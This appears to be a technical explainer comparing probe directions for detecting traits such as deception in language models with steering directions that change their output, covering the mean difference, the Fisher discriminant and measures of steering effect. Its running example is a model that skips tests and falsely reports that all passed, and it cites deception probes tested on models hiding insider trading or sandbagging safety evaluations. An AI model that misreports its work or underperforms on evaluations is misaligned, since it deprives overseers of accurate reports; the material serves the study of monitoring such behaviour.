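# Separate directions for monitoring and for steering language models

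## What are a monitoring direction and a steering direction?

A monitoring direction is a vector researchers use to detect a trait, such as deception, in a language model's internal state. A steering direction is a vector they add to that state to change what the model writes. Both techniques are applied while the model runs and don't change its weights, the numbers set during training. Both rely on the observation that language models represent many concepts as directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers have often used one direction for both jobs, but measurements up to late 2026 show that the direction that best detects a trait is often not the one that changes behaviour most.

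Suppose a company has a language model working on its software, and the model writes a report at the end of each day. One day it skips two of the tests it had to run, and its report may say that every test passed. The company could guard against this in two ways. A monitor can read the model's internal state as it writes and alert an engineer when that state resembles the states that accompany lies. Alternatively, a steering vector can shift the state so that the report is honest. The monitor doesn't change the text, so it depends on someone acting on the alert, while the steering vector changes the report and possibly much else that the model writes.

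*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. A model that misreads a log file and therefore reports that every test passed has made a false statement but has not lied.

### The residual stream and two things to do with it

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at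 the final token into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream at a given layer is the running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the attention heads and feed-forward blocks have added so far. Below, "activations" means these vectors, and h denotes one of them.

A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the activation h. Reading with a direction w means computing the dot product w·h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This score is a single number that is high when the activation lies far along w. A linear classifier that works this way is called a probe. Steering with a direction v means replacing h with h + a·v at a chosen layer and letting the model continue from there. The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the opposite way. Later layers work from the same running sum, so the addition becomes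 part of their input.

Suppose activations had two entries instead of several thousand. Honest reports have an average activation of (1, 2) and deceptive reports an average of (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction from honest to deceptive is (0.6, 0.8). While the model writes its report on the skipped tests, the activation is (2, 5), and the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. The average honest report scores 2.2 and the average deceptive one 7.2. If the threshold is halfway between them, at 4.7, the monitor raises an alert because 5.2 is above it.

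An engineer who wanted to steer with the same direction could subtract 5 times the vector, which gives an activation of (−1, 1) and a score of 0.2. Subtracting the vector always lowers the score, but its effect on the report isn't guaranteed, because the text depends on what the later layers compute from the altered activation.

### Finding a direction from labelled examples

Both kinds of direction usually come from labelled examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built theirs for deception from 306 true facts. Each fact appears in two versions, one with an opening instruction that describes the assistant as honest and one with an instruction that describes it as deceptive. A user then asks for a fact, and the assistant's reply begins identically in both versions, for instance with "The planet Pluto was reclassified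 as". Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words of the fact so that the reply could still turn out honest or deceptive. They read activations only from the reply's tokens, because the instruction contains the label and a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting the word "deceptive".

The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the honest examples, μ₀, from the average activation of the deceptive ones, μ₁. The result, μ₁ − μ₀, is the mean difference, which papers also call difference-in-means, DiffMean or mass-mean. It needs no training. When the examples come in pairs, whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made this a standard way to steer. Each of their pairs repeated a multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one for the behaviour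 of interest and the other for its opposite. They averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. People often use the name of their method, contrastive activation addition, for the mean difference itself.

Logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, fits a vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for deceptive examples and close to 0 for honest ones, where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An algorithm adjusts w and b until the errors on the training examples are small, normally with a penalty that keeps w from growing too large. The points where σ(w·h + b) equals one half form a flat boundary between the two classes, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. Scaled to length one, w is a direction that an engineer can also add to the activations.

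The mean difference depends only on the two class averages. Logistic regression also depends on how the examples scatter around their class averages, because its boundary is fitted to separate individual examples. A third method directly corrects the mean difference for this scatter, called the within-class covariance, and gives Fisher's linear discriminant, or the discriminant direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the corrected version to classify new statements of the same kind as its training data, and kept the uncorrected mean difference as its candidate for the direction along which a model represents truth.

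Researchers also have to choose which layer to read and how to combine the activations from a reply's tokens. Some use only the activation at the last token, and others average over all the tokens. A result for "the deception direction" of a model is therefore a result for a direction found with a particular method, data set and layer.

### Measuring detection and steering

The standard measure for a monitor is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose three deceptive reports score 7, 5 and 4 and three honest ones score 6, 3 and 2. The deceptive report scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it can be used to compare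 recipes that put their scores on different scales, such as logistic regression and the mean difference. A company that installs a monitor still has to choose the score that triggers an alert.

The steering effect is the change in a measure of behaviour when one adds a direction at a stated strength. In the running example, the measure could be the share of reports that give the test results correctly. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate written answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question. Marks and Tegmark asked models to label statements as true or false and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They then divided the shift that steering caused on false statements by the gap between false and true statements without steering. The result, called the normalised indirect effect, is 0 if steering did nothing and 1 if the model labelled false statements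 "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. A change in how a model judges statements is not the same as a change in what it writes unprompted, which is what matters for the daily report.

Steering strength also needs a unit, or a long vector will appear to work better than a short one. Bajwa and Poesio scale each vector so that a strength of 1 covers the gap between the average honest and the average deceptive example. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) sets the size of the push as a multiple of the activation's length.

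Steering also disturbs things that nobody wanted to change. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse, in the view of both GPT-4 and human readers, and restricted the strength for that reason. The side effect is the amount by which steering changes a model's predictions on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker measure it on neutral sentences taken from Wikipedia. For each sentence x they compare the model's probabilities for the next token without steering, p₀, and with it, p_T, and then average over the sentences:

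K = average of KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. K is zero when steering leaves the predictions unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at equal K so that none can do better simply by disturbing the model more. They point out that this control is imperfect, because two directions with the same effect on neutral sentences may disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

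Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. The formula, given for instance in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), is h − (h·w)w. Applied to the activation (2, 5) above, it gives (−1.12, 0.84), whose score along w is zero. Zou and colleagues compare the procedure to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers examine what an animal can no longer do after part of its brain is damaged. If the model still writes false reports after the ablation, that is evidence it did not rely on the direction, however well the direction separated honest reports from deceptive ones.

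### Labels from a supervisor that makes mistakes

The recipes above need labels, and so does measuring AUROC. In the Pluto example, the experimenters already had the labels because they wrote the instruction that determined them. The daily report has no such instruction, so someone has to look at past reports and decide which ones were lies. That person may be in a hurry or may not understand the code.

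In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this situation with a small model in place of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Labels from the small model, or from any other supervisor that makes mistakes, are called weak labels. Burns and colleagues had in mind future systems that might write a million lines of code, which no human could check for safety or for whether the model had described the code honestly.

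Mistakes in weak labels are seldom random. Burns and colleagues note that they depend on the example, which makes them harder to correct than evenly spread noise. An engineer who skims the daily reports will tend to miss fluent lies and mark clumsy but honest reports as suspicious. Clumsy writing is then a confound, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't the trait itself. A direction computed from these labels would point partly towards deception and partly towards clumsy writing.

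### How one direction came to do both jobs

The reuse of directions took shape in 2023. In June, Li and colleagues presented inference-time intervention, a method for making models more truthful. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues used the probes to choose the highest-ranking heads, then shifted those heads' activations towards truth during generation. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that others had trained to follow instructions, a score combining truthfulness and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method linked reading and steering closely, but less closely than later usage suggests, because the direction of the push did not come from the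 probes. Li and colleagues tried the probes' own directions but preferred the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. They set the size of the push separately, as a tuned multiple of the standard deviation of the activations along that direction.

*Representation Engineering* followed in October and used the same vector for both monitoring and steering. Zou and colleagues instructed models to be honest or dishonest while stating facts, paired the activations and took the differences. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to get a "reading vector" for honesty. This vector classified new examples of the same kind with over 90% accuracy. They summed its scores across the middle 20 layers and reversed the sign to get a lie detector that worked token by token. When they added the reading vectors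 to the activations, models that had been lying gave honest answers. When they subtracted them, a model that had correctly placed the world's highest mountain in the Himalayas said it was in the United States.

These demonstrations used a handful of prompts. Zou and colleagues also measured the effect on TruthfulQA, where the reading vector raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 35.9% to 42.4%. Control methods that did not rely on one fixed vector did better. They also warn that a representation that works for reading may not allow control.

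In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained several deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. According to Bajwa and Poesio, these included logistic regression, the mean difference and features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many simpler components). The training data came from models instructed to be honest or deceptive. The tests used harder material, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression did best at distinguishing deceptive replies from unrelated text. The company in the example would install a probe like this as its monitor, and the probe also yields a direction that looks ready to use for steering.

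By 2026, standard descriptions of the field included using the same direction for both monitoring and steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites the vectors of Zou and colleagues as a way to both decode a model's internal state and control its behaviour, and Sadeghi and Becker observe that steering methods often reuse a probe's direction. Luikham (2026), however, used different methods for the two tasks in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, detecting deception in Llama-3.1-70B with logistic regression and steering the same model with mean differences.

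To choose between these practices, the company with the unreliable reports has to answer two questions. The first is whether to use different methods to find its monitoring direction and its steering direction. The second is what to optimise if its only labels come from a hurried engineer or a smaller model. It could use those labels to optimise how well a score separates honest reports from lies, or how much a push along the direction changes what the model writes.

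## Why does the best classifier point away from the difference between class averages?

A score separates honest reports from deceptive ones if the two average scores are far apart and the scores vary little within each class. Among directions of length one, the mean difference puts the averages furthest apart, but it ignores variation within each class. The best classifier puts the averages somewhat closer together and cancels variation unrelated to honesty. To do this, it often uses entries of the activation that have the same average in both classes. The mean difference gives these entries zero weight, so the two directions differ.

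### An example with two entries

Suppose again that activations have only two entries. The first is 2 higher on average in deceptive reports than in honest ones, and the second has the same average in both classes, so the mean difference Δμ is (2, 0). Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both rise when a report is more technical. A monitor that uses the mean difference uses only the first entry, so it can misclassify a very technical honest report as deceptive.

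The second entry doesn't indicate honesty by itself, but it helps estimate how much of the first entry comes from technical language. Within a class, an increase of 1 in the second entry goes with an average increase of 0.8 in the first. Subtracting that part gives the score h₁ − 0.8h₂, which is the dot product with the direction (1, −0.8). The class averages of this score still differ by 2, but its variance within each class is 1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 1. The averages are therefore 3.3 standard deviations apart instead of 2.

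If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, the AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean difference gives an AUROC of 0.92 and the direction (1, −0.8) gives 0.99, so a monitor using the second direction would rank a random pair of reports wrongly about 1% of the time instead of 8%.

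For steering, the mean difference can work better than the better classifier. Suppose that what the model writes next depends only on the first entry. A push of length one along the mean difference changes that entry by 1. Scaled to length one, the better classifier is (0.78, −0.62), so a push of the same length along it changes the first entry by 0.78 and has 78% of the effect. It also changes the second entry by −0.62, which could unintentionally make the report less technical.

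### Deriving the discriminant

The same calculation works for thousands of entries. The within-class covariance Σ_W is then a matrix, with the variance of each entry on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of entries elsewhere. For a direction w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ, and the score has variance wᵀΣ_W w within each class. Fisher's discriminant is the direction that maximises the ratio

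J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w)

A change of coordinates that Marks and Tegmark describe makes the solution easy to see. Multiplying every activation by the matrix Σ_W^(−1/2) shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, until the variance within each class is 1 in every direction. With equal variation everywhere, the best direction is simply the one with the largest gap, which is the mean difference in the new coordinates, Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ. Expressing the same score in the old coordinates brings in the matrix a second time:

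w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

In the example, this formula gives (5.6, −4.4), which points along (1, −0.8).

The discriminant has a stronger claim to being the best monitor if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. The highest possible AUROC comes from ranking activations by their likelihood ratio, which is how probable an activation is among deceptive reports divided by how probable it is among honest ones. The logarithm of each Gaussian density contains the quadratic term −½hᵀΣ_W⁻¹h. Because the covariance is the same, the two quadratic terms cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

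(Σ_W⁻¹Δμ)·h + constant

The discriminant's score therefore ranks activations in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so no other score, linear or nonlinear, can separate the classes better. If the classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms don't cancel, and a curved boundary can do better.

Marks and Tegmark prove that, under the Gaussian assumptions, logistic regression finds the same direction when it has unlimited data. Under those assumptions, the probability that a report is deceptive has exactly the form σ(w·h + b), with w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. Training an ordinary probe with logistic regression therefore corrects for the covariance without computing it.

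### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when interpreting classifiers of brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example with two sensors in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The two weights are equally large even though the second sensor records none of the signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

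The imbalance is greater in another of their examples, where the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and the covariance makes the discriminant point along (1, 2). The uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

In Haufe and colleagues' terms, a filter is a vector that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern is a vector that describes how that signal appears in the data. Multiplying a filter w by Σ_h, the covariance of the activations with both classes taken together, gives its pattern. Each entry of Σ_h w is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the score, so it shows how that activation entry tends to change as the score rises.

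Applied to the discriminant, this conversion gives back the mean difference. If π is the share of deceptive reports, the overall covariance consists of the variation within the classes and the variation between them:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

Multiplying by w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_h w = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The bracket is positive, so Σ_h w points along Δμ. In the two-entry example with equal numbers of honest and deceptive reports, Σ_h has the rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which points along the mean difference (2, 0). The discriminant is therefore the filter for the signal, and the mean difference is the pattern of the same signal.

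Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested the distinction in *Navigating Neural Space* by inserting concepts into the inputs of image classifiers. For instance, they added a timestamp to some pictures of skin lesions and compared the activations with and without it. At all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on three data sets, the mean difference was closer than the weights of a linear classifier to the direction in which the inserted concept moved the activations. The classifier's weights separated the images better. The comparison favours the mean difference somewhat, because the direction it was compared with was itself a difference between activations.

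### How far apart the two directions can be

The angle between the discriminant and the mean difference depends on how unevenly the activations vary. Let κ, the condition number of Σ_W, be the largest variance along any direction divided by the smallest. The statistician C. Radhakrishna Rao discusses a bound, known as the Kantorovich inequality, on how far a matrix of this kind can turn a vector. For the discriminant it gives

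cos(Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, Δμ) ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ)

The cosine is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example, the largest variance is 1.8, along (1, 1), and the smallest is 0.2, along (1, −1), so κ is 9 and the bound is 0.6. The actual cosine is 0.78. The bound falls to 0.20 for κ = 100 and to 0.02 for κ = 10,000. In a space of several thousand dimensions, where the variance is far larger along some directions than others, the best classifier can therefore be almost perpendicular to the mean difference, though never exactly, because the bound is always above zero.

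A high condition number allows a large angle but doesn't guarantee one. If Δμ lies along an eigenvector of Σ_W, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, the cosine is 1 for any κ. The cosine is lowest when the mean difference combines the directions of largest and smallest variance in proportion to their standard deviations. For the example's covariance, a mean difference of (2, 1) meets this condition. Its discriminant points along (2, −1), and the cosine is exactly 0.6.

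Sadeghi and Becker found cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 between the mean difference and the version of the discriminant at the probe end of their comparison. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.25 requires a condition number of at least 62.

### Why steering might favour the mean difference

In an example from Marks and Tegmark, a model represents truth along a direction θ_t and an unrelated feature along a direction θ_f that is not perpendicular to θ_t. The unrelated feature varies from statement to statement but is equally common in true and false ones, so it averages out and the difference between the class averages points along θ_t. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from θ_f, which reduces the unrelated feature's influence on the score.

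If the unrelated feature varies much more than everything else, the discriminant approaches the part of θ_t perpendicular to θ_f. When the features are 60 degrees apart, this part is θ_t − 0.5θ_f. It works well as a probe because its score no longer changes with the unrelated feature, but steering with it removes half a unit of the unrelated feature for every unit of truth it adds.

The mean difference may not always steer better, because the effect of a push also depends on what the later layers compute. In the two-entry example, the 78% figure rests on the assumption that the model's text depends only on the first entry. The later layers might instead compute h₁ − 0.8h₂, as the probe does. Training could well produce such layers if cancelling irrelevant variation improves the model's predictions. A push along the discriminant would then have the larger effect, and a push along the mean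 difference would have 78% of that effect.

Nora Belrose addressed this uncertainty in a 2023 blog post for EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models. Belrose assumes that the model has its own version of the concept, which may differ from the one in the labels, and that some linear function β·h + α predicts it best. The engineer doesn't know β, but Belrose requires only that this function predict the engineer's labels better than a constant guess does. Belrose scores the predictions with a convex loss that falls as the prediction moves towards the correct label. The usual losses for training classifiers are of this kind.

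These assumptions imply that β·Δμ is positive. Otherwise, the model's function would score deceptive reports no higher on average than honest ones. For a convex loss, replacing each class's scores with their average can't increase the loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because the class averages differ in the wrong direction or not at all. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the model's function, which contradicts the assumption that the function does better.

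The labels don't constrain β in any other way. Its component perpendicular to Δμ can have any size and sign, so a push that is partly perpendicular to Δμ might strongly counteract the intended change. Belrose concludes that among pushes of equal length, one along the mean difference has the best worst case.

In the two-entry example, suppose the later layers use β = (0.5, 1). This function predicts the labels with an AUROC of 0.69, so it satisfies the assumption. A unit push along the mean difference changes its output by +0.5, but a unit push along the discriminant changes it by 0.5 × 0.78 − 0.62, or about −0.23. Subtracting the discriminant to make the report more honest would therefore make it more deceptive.

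The guarantee ensures only that the push goes the right way, and the effect may be close to zero. It also covers every β that beats a constant guess, including many that no real model would use, and it assumes that the effect on behaviour is linear. Belrose points out that if β were known, the best push would be along β, so an engineer with good evidence that the later layers work like the discriminant would have no reason to prefer the mean difference.

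*Representation Surgery* (2024) derives the mean difference in another way. Among transformations that multiply activations by a matrix and add a vector, it finds the one that gives one class the average of the other while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by squared distance. That transformation only adds the difference between the two averages. This is a reason to expect little unnecessary disturbance, but matching the averages doesn't ensure that the model's text changes.

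*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean difference maximises the product of how well a direction predicts the label and how much the activations vary along it. The discriminant maximises prediction alone, so it can be a direction along which activations hardly vary. Maximising variance alone gives the first principal component, which may have nothing to do with the label.

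They compared these directions on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, using training data in which the background always matched the type of bird. They trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the background direction and measured accuracy on the group of pictures where each classifier did worst. With the discriminant as the background direction, this accuracy was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as the direction moved towards the mean difference, stayed level somewhat beyond it, and fell again towards the principal component. The classifiers had evidently used the background along directions that the discriminant missed. The experiment involved training image classifiers, so it supports the explanation but does not show that the same holds for steering a language model.

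Fel and colleagues show that ablating the filter leaves information that another linear probe can recover, while ablating the pattern leaves none. In the two-entry example, a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.75 after ablation of the discriminant, but only 0.5 after ablation of the mean difference, which leaves only the second entry. If a model keeps lying after an engineer ablates its best monitoring direction, this may be because much of the signal is still there.

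### Confounds and small samples

Fel and colleagues derive their result by assuming that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to find the direction. When this assumption is false, the mean difference points partly towards confounds, such as the clumsy writing in the hurried engineer's labels.

The discriminant may give a confound less weight than the mean difference does, or more. Suppose honesty and report length each have their own entry in the activation vector, the two entries are uncorrelated within the classes, and the mean difference between the classes is (2, 2). If the within-class variance is 1 for honesty and 9 for length, the discriminant is (2, 0.22) and gives length little weight. If the variance for length is only 0.1, the discriminant is (2, 20) and depends almost entirely on length.

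Marks and Tegmark tried to remove a confound through their choice of data. In statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", truth correlates with a close association between the city and the country. Adding "not" reverses that correlation, so a mixture of plain and negated statements should cancel it. In LLaMA-2-13B, using this mixture raised the normalised indirect effect of the mean difference on false statements from 0.77 to 0.85. Mixing "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, and they could not explain the drop.

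Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean difference from text unrelated to truth that differed only in whether its last word was likely. Adding this direction to false statements had an effect of 0.70, almost as large as that of the direction from city statements. They suspect that it worked because truth and likelihood were strongly correlated (0.95) in the test statements. A large steering effect therefore does not prove that a direction represents the intended trait.

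The discriminant is harder to find with fewer examples than dimensions, because the examples don't vary at all in some directions and the estimate of Σ_W therefore has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple λ of the identity matrix before inverting, which gives (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ. As λ grows, the direction of this vector approaches that of the mean difference. As λ approaches zero, it approaches the direction of the part of Δμ that lies outside the variation seen within the classes. Every training example of a class gets the same score along that direction, so the separation looks perfect, but the scores of new examples will vary.

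Logistic regression has a related problem when there are more dimensions than examples. A flat boundary can then almost always separate the two classes without error, even if the labels are random. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that when the classes are separable, training without a penalty tends towards the maximum-margin direction. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, so a few borderline reports determine it. This direction may differ from the discriminant, so the formulas above describe a trained probe only approximately.

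Even a rough estimate of the covariance seems to help detection. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied probes that detect false statements made up by a model, using three models with about 7 billion parameters. A discriminant with a simplified covariance estimate closed about 73% of the gap between a classifier restricted to one direction and classifiers that use all dimensions. When they removed the direction of the mean shift, detection fell to chance. In their paired examples, then, the mean difference contained the signal, and most of the remaining improvement came from accounting for the variation around it.

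The mean difference is easier to estimate, but it can be an average of changes that have little in common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared the activation differences of individual training pairs with their average. Steering worked more reliably when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, but inconsistent lengths mattered less. Sadeghi and Becker found that a large part of the mean difference in Gemma, an open model from Google, neither helped to detect the concept nor changed the model's behaviour.

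## Why can a direction that reads a concept well have little effect on the output?

A probe can use any difference in the activations, whether or not the rest of the model uses it. Steering works only if the later layers turn the changed activation into different text. Those layers respond strongly to only a small part of the activation space, so a direction can separate two classes perfectly and still have almost no effect when an engineer adds it. This could happen even if activations varied equally in all directions, so it is a separate cause from the covariance of the activations.

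In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 of 26 onwards, a linear probe distinguished the invented names from the real ones with an AUROC of 1. Adding the mean difference between the activations for invented and real names should have made the model refuse to answer more often, but it refused less often. They also found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying this feature by up to 50 times didn't change the number of refusals.

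The same model always wrapped its JSON output in code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues built a direction by subtracting the output weights for the marker from those for an opening brace. This direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer. It was likely to affect the choice between the two tokens because it came from the weights that produce them.

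### From a push to a change in probability

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) derive a formula for how much a push to a model's activation promotes a concept. In its last step, a model gives each token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A small push v to the activation changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. J accounts for everything the later layers compute.

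Let x = Jv be the changes in the logits and p the probabilities before the push. The probability of token i then changes by approximately

pᵢ(xᵢ − x̄), where x̄ = Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ

A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average x̄. To measure a concept, Shafran and Geva choose a set of tokens that express it and define a vector r with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives a covariance in which each token counts in proportion to its probability:

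effect ≈ Cov_p(r, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

The standard deviation σ_p(Jv) is the capacity of the push, meaning how much it changes the output overall. The standard deviation σ_p(r) is the responsiveness of the concept in this context. The correlation is the alignment, which is high if the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens more than those of other likely tokens.

Suppose the daily report has reached "Two of the tests were", and the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.6, "skipped" 0.3 and "slow" 0.1. The concept is admitting the omission, so r = (0, 1, 0), and its responsiveness is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46. Three pushes with different effects on the logits give these results:

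| Change in logits (passed, skipped, slow) | Capacity | Alignment | Effect on "skipped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.46 | 1 | +0.21 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.49 | −0.80 | −0.18 |

For (0, 1, 0), the average change is 0.3, so the effect is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. Raising all three logits equally has no effect, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Raising only "passed" gives an average change of 0.6 and an effect of 0.3 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.18, even though the logit of "skipped" stays the same.

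A direction's score as a probe doesn't appear in this formula. If the later layers don't use a direction v, Jv is zero and so is the effect, however well v separates honest reports from deceptive ones.

### Measurements of the three factors

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths in each model. They used 50 concepts, including geographic locations and expressions of trust. For each concept, GPT-4.1 mini completed 304 sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is", in a way that expressed the concept. It also wrote a neutral completion of each opening. The concept's tokens were those that occurred in its training sentences but never in the neutral ones. Because there were only a few hundred neutral sentences, the list will include some ordinary words that happened not to occur in them.

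They first checked whether capacity predicts how much a push changes the output. For a push of length α, theory gives

KL ≈ ½α² × capacity²

where capacity is that of a push of length one. The prediction closely matched the measured divergence for 64 random directions. Sadeghi and Becker average the same kind of divergence over neutral sentences to measure side effects, so a direction with high capacity will tend to change unrelated text more as well. Its advantage in a comparison at equal length may therefore disappear in a comparison at equal side effect, where alignment matters more.

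The models' sensitivity was concentrated in few directions. Shafran and Geva calculated an effective number of dimensions, which equals k if a model is equally sensitive to k perpendicular directions and insensitive to the rest. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. These numbers don't imply a sharp boundary between directions that matter and those that don't, and the directions a model is sensitive to change with the text.

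Training a probe does not favour directions that the later layers use. At equal length, mean differences had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes and 90.4% more than random directions. Shafran and Geva could make probes steer better by restricting them to high-capacity directions, with a small loss in detection.

Responsiveness depends on the context and the concept, not on the direction. It is highest when the concept's tokens have a total probability of one half, and it approaches zero when they are almost impossible or almost certain. If "skipped" had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.3, then by the formula, raising its logit by 1 would increase its probability by about 0.001 instead of 0.21. Steering towards honesty may therefore have the least immediate effect when the model is almost certain to lie.

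One experiment tested this factor by increasing the strength of steering for as long as a language model still gave the text at least 80% of the top fluency score. The 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely received about 94.5% of the added probability. Random directions produced the same pattern, so the context seems to impose this limit. The limit is looser than the percentage suggests, because 2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens is about 6,400 tokens.

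Alignment also varies with the context. For any given activation, Shafran and Geva could calculate the direction that promotes a concept most for its capacity:

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀ F r

Here F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the derivative of the softmax, and G = JᵀFJ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. The formula resembles the regularised discriminant (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, but it corrects for the sensitivity of the output instead of the variation within classes. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosines below 0.2. A direction moved to another context had less than 10% of the alignment of that context's best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones. A fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between contexts with different best directions.

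The effect of a push also depends on its position. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last token had the highest capacity, but the mean difference for "green" had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing at the earlier word had 3.2 times the predicted effect on the probability that the model would answer "green".

Finally, Shafran and Geva added mean differences while the models processed 16,000 passages of web text, and compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the push suppress the concept. The formula predicts this reversal because capacity and responsiveness can't be negative, so only alignment determines the sign. The experiment adds evidence that the prediction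 holds for pushes of realistic size.

### Predicting which concepts can be steered

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test that requires no training and takes less work than computing the Jacobian's effects. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to the activation at an earlier layer. The test measures linear accessibility, the share of prompts for which the correct token already has the highest logit at that layer.

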